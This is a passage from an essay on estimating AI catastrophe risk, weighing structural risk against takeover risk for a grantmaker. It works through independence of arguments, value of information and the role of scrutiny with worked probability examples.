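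An argument in prose can't contain an arithmetic mistake, but the example suggests that this is a small advantage, because the theory behind the argument is just as likely to be wrong without numbers. Arithmetic mistakes, like the one in *AI Survival Stories*, are also the easiest to catch once someone has published the calculation.

The formula's P(A) term can also express the general distrust that a chain leaves out. Someone who thinks long, abstract arguments about the future are sound only a quarter of the time can use that figure for P(A), and others can ask for her evidence. She should apply the same standard to arguments for safety, since some are just as long and abstract.

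Additional arguments can reduce the doubt if they are independent. If two arguments each have a 40% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 16%. But many structural arguments share the assumptions that AI will replace most human work and that governments will respond too slowly. If an error in those assumptions would invalidate both arguments, the chance that both are flawed could be nearly 40%.

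### Size, uncertainty and scrutiny

A complaint that structural risk has no step-by-step estimate could be about the size of the risk, the uncertainty of any estimate, or how little scrutiny the argument has had. These concerns are easy to confuse, and they matter in different ways to someone deciding what to work on.

Suppose a grantmaker is choosing between two programmes that cost the same. One would cut the risk of takeover by a tenth, and the other would cut the risk of structural catastrophe by a tenth. If she puts takeover at 5%, she should choose the structural programme whenever she thinks the structural risk is above 5%. She doesn't need an exact figure, but she does have to judge which risk is larger. If she always supports the takeover programme because only takeover has a probability estimate, she is acting as if the structural risk were below 5%.

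*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who feared a disaster had no large statistical trials to support them. The paper argues that risk managers often have to derive imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny, so acting on them doesn't require acting on every one-in-a-trillion threat. Many estimates for AI as a whole are indeed far from tiny, but very few people have published one for structural risk alone, and a high estimate isn't necessarily correct.

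Uncertainty affects how much the grantmaker would gain by finding out more. Suppose she thinks the structural risk is equally likely to be 1% or 11%, an average of 6%. If she has to choose now, she should pick the structural programme, which would reduce the risk by an average of 0.6 percentage points. If she could first learn the true figure from a study, she would pick the takeover programme if the structural risk were 1%, for a reduction of 0.5 points, and the structural programme if it were 11%, for a reduction of 1.1. The average is 0.8, so the study improves the expected result by a third. If she were already sure that the risk was 6%, the study would be useless, although her best estimate would be the same.

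This calculation assumes she can assign probabilities to the 1% and the 11%. Grossi's distinction between risk and uncertainty is a reason to doubt that she can. If she can't, she could look for programmes that would help across a wide range of possible risks.

An argument can receive plenty of scrutiny and remain very uncertain. Formal reviewers, superforecasters and philosophical critics have examined Carlsmith's chain, and the probabilities people draw from it still differ enormously. One person can also give a precise estimate of structural risk without anyone else checking it. Its narrow range may show only that the person didn't consider many alternatives.

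Little scrutiny alone doesn't mean that the risk is lower than it seems. Suppose the grantmaker would estimate a 10% risk if she took an argument at face value, but she thinks a careful review has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw that would lower her estimate to 2%. Her estimate before the review should already be 6%, the average of the two. Using 10% would ignore the chance of a flaw, and using 2% would assume that the review had already found one.

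A review is likely to be more useful for an argument that few people have examined, since the first critics usually find the largest mistakes. A grantmaker who is unsure about structural risk could pay several people to write step-by-step chains for it independently, and pay others to look for flaws in the chains. She would learn more if everyone agreed beforehand to publish whatever they found. Then, if they failed to find a plausible chain, she would know that people had looked for one.
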